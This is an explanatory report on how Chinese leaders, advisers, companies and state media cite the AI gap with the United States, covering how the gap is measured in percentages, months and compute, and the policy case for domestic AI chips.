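# How China Uses the AI Gap with the United States in Its Policy Debates

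## Who speaks about the gap in China, and to whom

The gap between Chinese and American artificial intelligence is the distance between the best AI models built in the two countries. Chinese officials, company founders, scholars and state media cite it when they argue about whether China should make its own AI chips or buy American ones, how much public money to spend on AI, whether companies should give their models away, and how far to cooperate with Washington. Some describe the gap as large and others as small, and they often measure different things. A performance gap is a difference in test or ranking scores, usually in percent. A time lag is the number of months between an American model reaching a level and a Chinese model matching it. A compute gap is the difference in computing power available to developers in each country.

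A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run. Chinese sources usually call such a model "open source", though its developer may keep the training data private. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. Engineers count it in floating-point operations. It comes mostly from specialised chips, the best of which are American designs. Export controls are the US rules that restrict the sale to China of those chips and the machines that make them. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it imitates the other's abilities. The US government accuses Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

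A few dates recur in the Chinese arguments. The first three below appear in *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China.

- October 2022: the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and other hardware for training AI.
- November 2022: the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. Baidu, the Chinese search company, answered with ERNIE Bot in March 2023.
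- January 2025: the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, which cost less than similar American models and unsettled stock markets around the world.
- July 2026: Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released Kimi K3. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world; by mid-September, ABC News reported, newer American models had pushed it down to ninth.
- October 2026: Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and published its weights in November.

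In December 2026, the strongest public models are American. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, is about three months behind them. Chinese laboratories remain short of advanced chips. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, July 2026) found that these laboratories still trained frontier models largely on Nvidia-class hardware outside China.

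### Leaders and plans

The Politburo, the Communist Party's top two dozen or so officials, meets every so often for a "collective study session". An outside expert lectures, the members discuss the lecture, and Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, gives a speech. Xinhua, the state news agency, then publishes an official summary, called a readout, and outsiders rarely see more than that.

The Politburo has held two study sessions on AI, in 2018 and on 25 April 2025. *坚持自立自强 突出应用导向 推动人工智能健康有序发展*, a bilingual edition of the second readout from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies the lecturer as Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. In it, Xi tells the party to "face up to the gaps" but gives no figure for their size. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the Asia Society, explains in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology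 policy, that experts inform the leaders at these meetings and Xi signals his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. In the same collection, Helen Toner of Georgetown University notes how little the message has changed over the years. The readout does not mention large language models, and Zheng's field is computer vision and pattern recognition. So although the members may have heard an estimate of the gap at the session, it is hard to argue from a readout that the leadership holds any particular one.

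Party committees pass these texts down the hierarchy. *数学科学学院党员学习材料* (2026), a study pack for party members in the mathematics school at East China Normal University in Shanghai, opens with a speech in which Xi calls five-year plans an important political advantage. It also includes his remarks at a symposium on basic research, followed by an account of the city's party leaders studying them.

The same thing happens to speeches for foreigners. On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech to an international audience, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Xi 2026), which called for a fair system of global AI governance. Twelve days later the speech was the first item on the agenda of the party committee at Jishou University, a provincial institution. In the speech Xi asked how everyone could benefit if the "divide" (鸿沟) kept widening. The April 2025 readout uses that word for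 the global divide that China offers to help bridge, and "gap" (差距) for China's own shortcomings. Someone reading only in English can easily confuse the two.

China's five-year plans set priorities for ministries, provinces, banks and companies. The National People's Congress, the legislature, and the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), an advisory body, both meet each March. Delegates to both reviewed the draft of the current plan, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence*. The legislature adopted the plan at its session of 5 to 12 March 2026. AI appears 52 times in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan, by the economist Martin Chorzempa's count in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the new plan. The mood had also shifted from five years earlier, when science policymakers mostly worried about falling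 too far behind the United States, as the researcher Meicen Sun recalls in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026).

These documents set a direction but leave a lot open. Triolo calls them high-level guidance, and Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy texts, finds the new plan full of aspirations but with few specifics. People at lower levels can therefore argue over what the priorities mean, and a figure for the gap is useful to anyone who wants a vague priority interpreted as support for their own project.

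### Advisers and founders

Members of the two national academies (academicians) and staff of state research institutes address the leadership directly, seeking research money and a place for their field among the national priorities. In January 2026, Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) lectured at a Politburo session on future industries, according to CSIS's *发挥比较优势 坚持稳中求进 推动我国未来产业发展不断取得新突破*. CAICT is a state institute that also publishes comparisons with the United States. One puts Chinese use of cloud computing at about 28 percent and American use at about 60 percent. CAICT is not a neutral source, because it both measures China's shortfalls and recommends remedies, though that alone doesn't make its numbers wrong.

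It is unclear how much of this advice reaches policymakers. In *Whole-of-Nation Innovation*, Groenewegen-Lau (2024) thinks that research organisations and state companies almost certainly lobby for support in Beijing, but that outsiders can hardly tell what the lobbying achieves, and that unspoken limits on public debate weaken advisers' recommendations. Some meetings held to gather advice seem to serve more to give instructions. When the CPPCC gathered non-party experts on 21 September 2026 to discuss technological self-reliance, its secretary-general urged them to align their research with national priorities, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Wants To Break Free From Western Tech Dependence* (2026). Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had told the academicians much the same in July, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance*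 (2026).

Founders and company executives have more audiences than anyone else, and those audiences reward different claims. Customers want to hear that the product is as good as the American one. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, presented its Qwen3.8-Max model in July 2026 as a challenger to the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. Foreign customers matter especially, because Graylin and colleagues heard at the Shanghai conference that Chinese users pay little for text models and a growing share of the laboratories' revenue comes from abroad. The same industry talked to American visitors about constraints, and most often asked that Washington take Chinese firms off its sanctions and export-control lists. Several people argued that a shortage of compute makes models less safe because laboratories cut corners on testing. These are one American analyst's notes on private conversations,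 so they show what Chinese companies wanted Americans to hear, which may differ from what the companies tell ministries. Local and central governments are also seeking shares in AI startups, but a founder who hopes to expand overseas has reason to refuse, because state ownership can be a liability there.

Security officials use American models as a warning. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as systems that make it easier to find and exploit software weaknesses. Chen can make this argument as long as American models are powerful, even if Chinese models are too.

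### State media at home and abroad

The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) ranks Chinese sources by authority, drawing on Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst. Leaders' speeches and ministry statements rank highest. An editorial in *People's Daily* is also highly authoritative, because the paper represents the party's Central Committee. Articles signed by individual scholars carry less weight. *Global Times*, a commercial tabloid under *People's Daily*, has no real authority, although foreign journalists quote it constantly. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss still finds such pieces informative about the limits of acceptable debate. A *Global Times* article about how small the gap has become is therefore evidence that editors are allowed to print the claim, but weak evidence that the leadership believes it.

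The language of a publication is a rough guide to its audience. Chinese-language outlets tell officials and the public what the leadership wants and what it has achieved. English-language outlets try to persuade foreigners, which the party calls external propaganda. According to China Media Project (2026), a group that studies Chinese media, Xi linked this work to the softer phrase "telling China's story well" in a 2013 address to propaganda officials. *China Daily*, the main English-language state newspaper, lists "external communication" among its political responsibilities. Its editor wrote about how AI could help with that work in an article for *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal, which party members read. China Media Project (2026) doubts that the persuasion works very well. State accounts with a combined 133 million followers shared one military video about Taiwan, and it drew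 fewer than 20,000 likes.

### Three official terms

Self-reliance (自立自强) is the party's term for mastering key technologies at home. Xi called for it in core digital technologies in 2016, several years before the US sanctions that later speakers cite as the reason for it.

"Independent and controllable" (自主可控) is the official standard for hardware and software that foreign governments cannot cut off. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) translates 自主 in a related phrase as both "indigenous" and "independent", but a chip can be indigenous without being independent. If a company in Shenzhen designs a chip and a factory in Taiwan makes it, the design is indigenous, but the supply is not independent as long as Washington can stop the factory from making it. An American chip that Washington allows to be sold to China also fails the standard, however good it is, because Washington could later block the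 sales.

The new whole-nation system (新型举国体制) is the official term for mobilising state, company and university resources behind a technology goal. It is modelled on the Mao-era programme that produced nuclear weapons and missiles after the break with the Soviet Union. Party leaders have promoted the new system since 2019, and in 2023 Xi set up a Central Science and Technology Commission to oversee it. Unlike the Mao-era programme, the new system gives private firms and market incentives a role in choosing and carrying out projects, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi’s ‘New National System’ Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment*.

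Beijing credits the system with achievements including the BeiDou navigation satellites and the C919 airliner. That credit is partly retrospective, since both came out of a set of megaprojects for 2006 to 2020, and most of that period had passed before the term became prominent. Groenewegen-Lau also doubts that the state concentrates resources in the way the name implies. Other researchers have identified around 50 priority technologies, which is too many to concentrate resources on, and funding and patent data show no clear ranking among them. No authoritative list exists. The nearest substitute is a state-affiliated newspaper's inventory of 35 technologies in which foreigners have a stranglehold on China.

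### Chip self-reliance before ChatGPT

China's planners first included semiconductors in their plans in 1956, and for decades, until 2013 and 2014, they treated the industry mainly as a matter of economic development. DigiChina's *Chips for China I* (2022) traces this change through official texts. In 2011 the State Council, China's cabinet, called chips a foundation of the economy. In its 2014 outline for the industry, it added that they safeguard national security, and an accompanying article in *People's Daily* warned that this might be the industry's last window of opportunity.

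In October 2014 the industry ministry announced a national chip investment fund, which raised about $20 billion. A second round in 2019 had about $32 billion in registered capital. In the Made in China 2025 plan of 2015, the State Council set a target of meeting 40 percent of the country's demand for chips with domestic production by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. Tiffert reports in *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism* that Chinese-owned firms met 5.9 percent of demand in 2020, or 15.9 percent with foreign-owned factories in China included. Tiffert blames the shortfall mostly on domestic causes, such as a shortage of skilled people, fraud, and local governments that preferred to back prestigious foreign manufacturers over Chinese ones.

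Chinese leaders have used the AI gap to argue for domestic technology since at least 2017. In its AI development plan of July that year, the State Council acknowledged that "there is still a gap" between China and developed countries, and listed high-end chips among the things China lacked (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). It also set a goal of making China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. In 2018, within weeks of US sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE, Xi told leading scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for".

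All of this came before ChatGPT and the controls of October 2022, so neither can be the origin of the policy, though they did change its tone. Triolo observes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that the 2021 plan still treated chips and AI as part of ordinary modernisation, while the 2026 plan refers much more openly to breaking bottlenecks and keeping control of critical technologies.

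## How the gap is measured, and why the figures disagree

When Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to face up to the gaps, the readout gave no figure. Most of the figures people cite come from analysts and testing organisations outside China. In 2026, estimates given as percentages have ranged from under 3 percent to about 15 percent, and those given as time have ranged from two months to eight or more. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "the gap" to mean different things. The rest comes from choices about tests, models and dates, which people seldom mention when they quote the figures.

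### Percentages

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's institute HAI, puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent in March 2026. The figure is based on ratings from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of the Chinese model's rating.

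In an Elo system only the differences between ratings mean anything. If two models are d points apart, the share of votes that the higher-rated one should win, leaving ties aside, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a 39-point gap, people would prefer the American model's answer to the Chinese model's about 56 percent of the time.

The 2.7 percent figure is much less useful because it depends on where Arena set the start of its scale. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, all the predicted votes would stay the same, but the gap would fall to 1.6 percent. If it subtracted 1,000 points, the gap would be 8.4 percent. The choice of which rating to divide by can also change the result. In the same month, the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 49 points, which is 3.3 percent of the higher rating and 3.4 percent of the lower one. Stanford HAI gives both percentages in different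 places.

Percentages on this scale also make large differences look small. In May 2023 the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 174 points, or 15.2 percent, which was enough to win about 73 percent of the votes.

Still, a 39-point lead is narrow, and Stanford HAI had reason to write that the gap had "effectively closed" on this measure. But Arena measures which answers people prefer, and a model can please voters and still fail at a long programming job. Stanford HAI also cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that extra data from Arena improves a model's results on Arena-style tests, so a high rank may partly reflect training tailored to Arena.

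Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company, publishes a different percentage. It put the gap at 10 to 15 percent on average over the previous year, then at 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap had fallen to about 3 percent by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Neither article defines the percentage. ChinaTechNews mentions LiveBench, a public ranking based on test scores, so it may be a difference in average scores.

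Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 15 percent early in 2026, and Stanford put it at 2.7 percent in March. Whatever Bloomberg measured, it can't be the same thing Stanford measured. China Daily printed both sets of numbers in one article, and a reader could easily take them for a single series.

If the percentage is a difference in test scores, it depends heavily on which tests are used. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro. On one university mathematics competition, V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's mathematics tests are saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to full marks that their scores don't show which is better. GPT-5.5 led by 6 percentage points on graduate-level science questions, 33 on abstract puzzles, 34 on moving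 software from one programming language to another, and 39 on hacking challenges.

Testing firms replace old tests with harder ones, which makes it difficult to follow the gap over time. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says that in mid-2023 four fairly simple tests helped to define the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists 14 "legacy" tests alongside the nine that make up its current index. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 with Artificial Analysis at its launch in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. That is a shortfall of about 5 percent. On Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, a separate scale for comparing models over time, the shortfall was about 8 percent in early December, after Anthropic had released a stronger model.

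### Months behind

A time lag is easier to picture than a percentage, and it doesn't depend on where a scale starts. Analysts calculate it either by looking up a date or by converting points into months, and the two methods can give answers that differ by months.

Raschka's figure of about three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro depends on the date of measurement. On 3 December the model had 337 points on the Progress Index, against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. An American model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the lag was only 64 days. The model did not change in between, but this kind of lag grows by a day every day until the next strong release, then drops. The same speaker can therefore honestly say "two months" in November and "three months" in December.

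Raschka also compares open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons usually give similar results because, as the research group Epoch AI points out, nearly all leading Chinese models have been open-weight. But some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. On Arena in March, the best open-weight model was 49 points behind, while the best Chinese model, which was closed, was 39 behind.

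Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many tests into one scale, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese score and calculated how long ago the leading American model had last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Up to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months. It was never shorter than four months and peaked at 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed the original GPT-4. For the first months of 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones and found that the open-weight models trailed by an average of four months and 8 points.

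The lag implied by an 8-point gap depends on the rate of progress used to convert points into months. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or one point every 26 days. At that rate, 8 points would be nearly seven months, not four. The mismatch seems to arise because American models had sped up. The best score rose by 11.4 points from GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 21 points a year. At that rate, 8 points take four and a half months. A long-run average makes the lag look longer whenever the leaders are accelerating.

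Several organisations have estimated how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails US models, which makes it a good example. DeepSeek released it on 24 April 2026, and it scores 149.24 on Epoch AI's index.

| Method | American model used for comparison | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Points converted at 14 a year, on release day | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.71) | 10.7 |
| The same, had DeepSeek released it two days earlier | GPT-5.4 Pro (158.55) | 8.0 |
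| Date when an American model first reached the score | GPT-5 (150.00) | 8.5 |
| The US government's tests | GPT-5 | about 8 |
| DeepSeek's published results | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, one day before DeepSeek's model came out. That release adds 2.7 months to the converted lag. It doesn't change the lag based on dates, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

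A small difference in score can change the gap in months considerably. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scores 151.00, less than two points higher. The first American model to reach that level was Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was only five months behind. American scores had barely moved between August and November, so a Chinese model just above that plateau appears several months closer to the American frontier than one just below it. The difference between the two Chinese models is within the margin of error. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for V4 Pro runs from 147.46 to 151.23, and that range alone means its lag could be anything from about five months to about ten.

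### The American government's tests

CAISI based its estimate of eight months on item response theory, a method from exam design. The agency treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function. This S-shaped curve equals one half when ability and difficulty are equal and approaches 1 as ability increasingly exceeds difficulty. CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then compares the Chinese model's ability with those of earlier American models.

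On the resulting scale, which has about the same spacing as Arena's, GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. The American lead is 460 points on this scale, compared with 39 on Arena a month earlier. Part of the difference arises because GPT-5.5 was brand new. But CAISI gave Claude Opus 4.6, which led Arena in March, 999 points, still about 200 more than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Most of the remaining difference probably arises because Arena asks people which answer they prefer, while CAISI checks whether a model has completed a hard task.

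DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI included tests that DeepSeek had not reported, two of which are not fully public, and chose its tests before seeing any results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on the graduate-level science questions, so the lower scores on other tests are unlikely to come from a badly configured model. The most likely reason for the six-month difference between the two estimates is that a developer can choose to publish the tests on which its model does best.

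CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the answer, but Epoch AI's own index also places V4 Pro next to GPT-5. The eight-month estimate is therefore probably about right for that model. It is less reliable for China as a whole, because V4 Pro was only the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had tested, and Kimi K2.6 was already ahead of it on Epoch AI's index.

Kimi K3 arrived in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) compared the model's high Arena rank with CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap and suggested that the American lead might have collapsed, but the two are different measures. Raschka's estimate put Kimi K3 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. The same method with Epoch AI's scores gives 144 days, though the margin of error on Kimi K3's score is wide enough to allow 95. By either estimate, the lag had shrunk a good deal since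 April but had not disappeared.

The gap also varied by field. Government testers at Britain's AISI and America's CAISI found Kimi K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models at hacking tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The previous November, CAISI had reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, particularly in cybersecurity and mathematics.

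### Forecasts and hidden models

Forecasts of the lag also disagree. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the shrinking lag of open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' main index. The line reached zero on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days using the same company's Progress Index. Dborin had put little weight on the forecast, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed flat throughout the period at just under five months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the lag could instead grow to as much as nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

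A lag of a few months matters because the leading models are improving quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from the evaluation group METR on how long a task each model can handle, and estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months. Given how fast closed models were improving, that lag meant the best closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models could.

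All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American laboratory waits three months before selling access to a new model and a Chinese one waits a month, a public lag of three months means a real lag of five. If both wait equally long, the public figure is correct. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the waits differ, and the error could be as large as the lag itself.

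### Computing power

The compute gap is much wider than the gap between models. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

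Huawei does not publish the number of chips, so the two researchers estimated it from satellite pictures. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings and estimated how much heat these could remove, which gives a rough figure for the power the computers inside can draw. Then they used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips would have filled the buildings, assuming four months from sale to installation. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

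Cottier and Bye compared Chinese and American chips by converting both to Nvidia H100 equivalents. A 910C is worth about 0.76 of an H100, and Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 are worth about 2.5 each. They estimated that Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000, and that Colossus 2 has about 14 times as many. If the Colossus 2 figure is exact, the interval puts Horinger at about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will have about 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still far fewer than Colossus 2 has today.

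The seven percent figure compares two building sites, and other ways of counting give other ratios. Since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That is roughly seven to one, half the ratio between the two sites. The gap in chip production is much wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. None of these figures includes the Nvidia hardware that Chinese laboratories use in other countries, on which they still trained many of their best models in 2026. A speaker who wants to show how badly China needs its own chips can fairly cite the production ratio, but it overstates the shortage faced by a Chinese laboratory with foreign data centres.

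### What the experts say

Chinese experts who put a number on the gap usually say it is small. Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged and was now two to three months behind, or about one generation of models. In June 2026 Chi Zhang, who runs Alibaba Cloud's business with financial firms, put the lag at "100 days" but conceded that China was still behind in computing power. *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026), published in a newspaper that Alibaba owns, reported his comments.

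Neither estimate came with a method, but the second can be checked against Epoch AI's index. The best Chinese model on the index that June was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. At its release in May, it was 159 days behind the first American model with at least the same score, or 103 days at the most favourable end of Epoch AI's margin of error. The "100 days" estimate was therefore about as optimistic as the data allowed, and it came from someone whose employer sells the model. Yu Xiaohui, formerly of the state institute CAICT, gave no single figure in China Daily, but said that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic abilities and weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. That description fits the test results better than any number of days.

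A much larger figure was circulating two years earlier, in May 2024, when the technology news site TMTPost headlined a speech by its founder, Zhao Hejuan, with the claim that China was ten years behind. In the speech, Zhao (2024, *TMTPost CEO*) argued that China could hardly build up the necessary computing power, data and capacity for innovation within ten years. This has proved a poor forecast of how Chinese models would score.

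Zhao's objection to time lags has held up better. Many people said at the time that China was one or two years behind, because Chinese companies had taken about that long to match each American model. Zhao replied that this measured how quickly China could match a model that someone else had already built. China might need only two or three years to build a model like GPT-5 with the original to imitate, Zhao argued, but might not manage it in a decade without one. Distillation strengthens this objection, because a laboratory that trains on an American model's answers can keep its lag short only while there is an American model ahead of it. The lags of 2026 are much shorter than the ones Zhao was discussing, but they still measure how quickly China follows, and a Chinese laboratory could stay three months behind for years without ever being able to take the lead.

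## The argument for Chinese chips

One conclusion that Chinese officials and executives draw from the gap is that China must make its own AI chips. They rarely set out the whole argument in one place, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Chinese models trail the best American ones.
2. They trail mainly because Chinese developers have less computing power.
3. Foreign governments can cut off the supply of chips and of the software that goes with them.
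4. So China must build both at home.

The argument for Chinese chips rests mainly on the threat of a cut-off. If American chips were always for sale, a shortage of compute would be a reason to buy more of them. A country that fears a cut-off has reason to make its own chips even if its models are level with everyone else's. The argument therefore doesn't need a figure for the AI gap, and people made it before the current figures existed. A 2023 Chinese article translated by CSIS (2023) argues that repeated American embargoes on Chinese companies are a reason to build a domestic chip supply chain. *Review and Prospect of the Development of China's New-Generation Information Technology Industry* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case from weaknesses across the electronics industry: too few domestic core components, outdated chipmaking processes and foreign control of high-end software.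 Yu Xiaohui, one of its authors, lectured to the Politburo in January 2026.

### What Xi told the Politburo

The most authoritative text is the readout of the 25 April 2025 study session. In it, Xi credits the party with an overall leap in China's AI capabilities but says that shortcomings and weak points (短板弱项) remain in basic theory and key core technologies. He tells the party to face up to the gap (正视差距) and redouble its efforts. He then asks for stronger basic research, a concentrated effort to master high-end chips and basic software, and an "independent and controllable" (自主可控) system of AI hardware and software.

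Xi makes only part of the argument for Chinese chips. He gives no figure for the gap and mentions neither the United States nor export controls. He also doesn't blame the gap on a shortage of compute. He discusses computing infrastructure separately, in a paragraph that begins with China's plentiful data and huge market. He only implies the threat of a cut-off, with the words "independent and controllable". Because he puts basic theory ahead of chips, the passage can be used to argue for funding mathematics as easily as for funding chips.

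English translations of the key sentence differ. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) has "face up to the gaps", while Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, has "face these gaps squarely". The Chinese noun, 差距, has no plural form, and the sentence has no word for "these". Bishop's version ties the gap to the weak points in the previous sentence, which is probably right, but it makes it harder to see that 差距 could also mean the distance to the leading country. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), from a Georgetown University research centre, has "face disparities head-on" and omits the sentence about weak points. Its readers go straight from China's great leap to the disparities, without learning where Xi located them.

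The specialists in DigiChina's forum on the session disagreed about the purpose of the chip passage. Triolo read it as a direct response to American policy and to what the leaders probably see as an existential threat from falling behind in AI. He had in mind the planned AI Diffusion Framework, a US rule that would have sorted countries into tiers for access to advanced chips. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought instead that Beijing saw a competition it could win by putting AI to use, and that DeepSeek's success had not changed the strategy. Kevin Neville, another independent researcher, thought China was doing what many governments do when they feel exposed to shocks from abroad.

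Triolo's account explains the urgency of the argument for Chinese chips well but its content less well, since in 2017 the State Council had already listed high-end chips among the things China lacked. The difference between Triolo and Loke also affects which chips China needs. Catching up with the best American models requires chips that can train models of that quality, while running good models cheaply in factories and hospitals requires chips that can serve them, which is a much easier standard for Chinese chips to meet.

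Bishop concluded that the session was bad news for Nvidia and good news for Huawei. He also thought the two countries could no longer turn back from building separate AI systems, however far Washington relaxed its controls. That is a strong claim to base on a readout, but it follows from the "independent and controllable" standard, which no American chip can meet.

### The chip goal in the five-year plan

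Eleven months later, the National People's Congress wrote Xi's phrases into the *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), which has three main passages on the subject. The chapter on core technologies promises "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) to achieve decisive breakthroughs in six fields, with integrated circuits listed first and basic software fourth. A box on frontier research adds high-performance AI chips and a reliable basic software stack, the layers of software between a chip and the programs that run on it. The chapter on computing power repeats Xi's April 2025 formula almost word for word, but it calls for cultivating an "ecosystem" (生态) where Xi had spoken of building an independent and controllable "system" (系统). An ecosystem also requires other companies to write software for Chinese chips and buy them. The wording was already settled by the time delegates saw the draft, judging by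 the bilingual text in Sinocism's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*.

None of these passages contains a number, though elsewhere in the same document the planners set targets of about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power and 500,000 advanced 5G base stations. They may have left numbers out here because the industry missed Made in China 2025's targets for domestic chips by a wide margin. In DigiChina's forum on the plan, Triolo offers a more flattering explanation, which could also be true. He says Beijing no longer thinks in terms of catching up on one manufacturing process and wants to strengthen chips, software, data and applications together.

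The passages also do not require anyone to use Chinese chips. The planners promise that the government will buy more products developed in China, but they want to expand imports of advanced equipment that the country urgently needs, which leaves room for companies that would rather buy abroad.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China noticed that the plan also responds to the shortage by trying to reduce waste. In her view, making better chips is now an engineering problem that the state can do little to speed up, but it can do more about waste. The planners want to pool computing power nationally, stop local governments from building unneeded data centres, and move organisations from their own scattered servers to large cloud providers. These measures would give Chinese developers more usable compute without any new chips.

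### Huawei as evidence and as seller

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. In 2019, Washington barred the company from buying advanced components (Lim, 2025, *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*). Its executives can therefore argue from experience that foreign supply is unsafe.

On 10 June 2025 *People's Daily* ran a front-page interview with Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder and chief executive (*The More Open a Country Is*, 2025). Asked about warnings against using Huawei's Ascend chips, Ren replied that the Americans were exaggerating Huawei's achievements. He said its single chips were still "a generation behind" American ones (落后美国一代), but Huawei made up for this by using better algorithms, finding gains that don't depend on shrinking transistors, and wiring many chips together. The result, he said, was good enough for practical use.

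The estimate was fair at the time, though a little generous. At Cottier and Bye's conversion rates, Huawei's 910C had about 30% of the computing power of Nvidia's B200 and was somewhat less powerful than the older H100. The gap has since grown. Epoch AI (2026) put it at about four years, finding that Huawei's 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, delivers roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Ren's point about clusters is better supported. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 chips at high speed, while a comparable Nvidia rack links 72, and Epoch AI considers this arguably the area where Huawei is most competitive.

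Ren argued for openness and basic research as well as self-reliance. *People's Daily* took its headline from his remark that openness drives a country to improve. He also insisted that without basic research "we'll never catch up with the U.S.", as translated in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research* (Schneider, 2025). *China Daily* presented the interview to foreign readers with a different emphasis. *Huawei founder remains optimistic despite US curbs* (Ma, 2025) quoted industry insiders who believed that American restrictions were speeding up China's technological progress.

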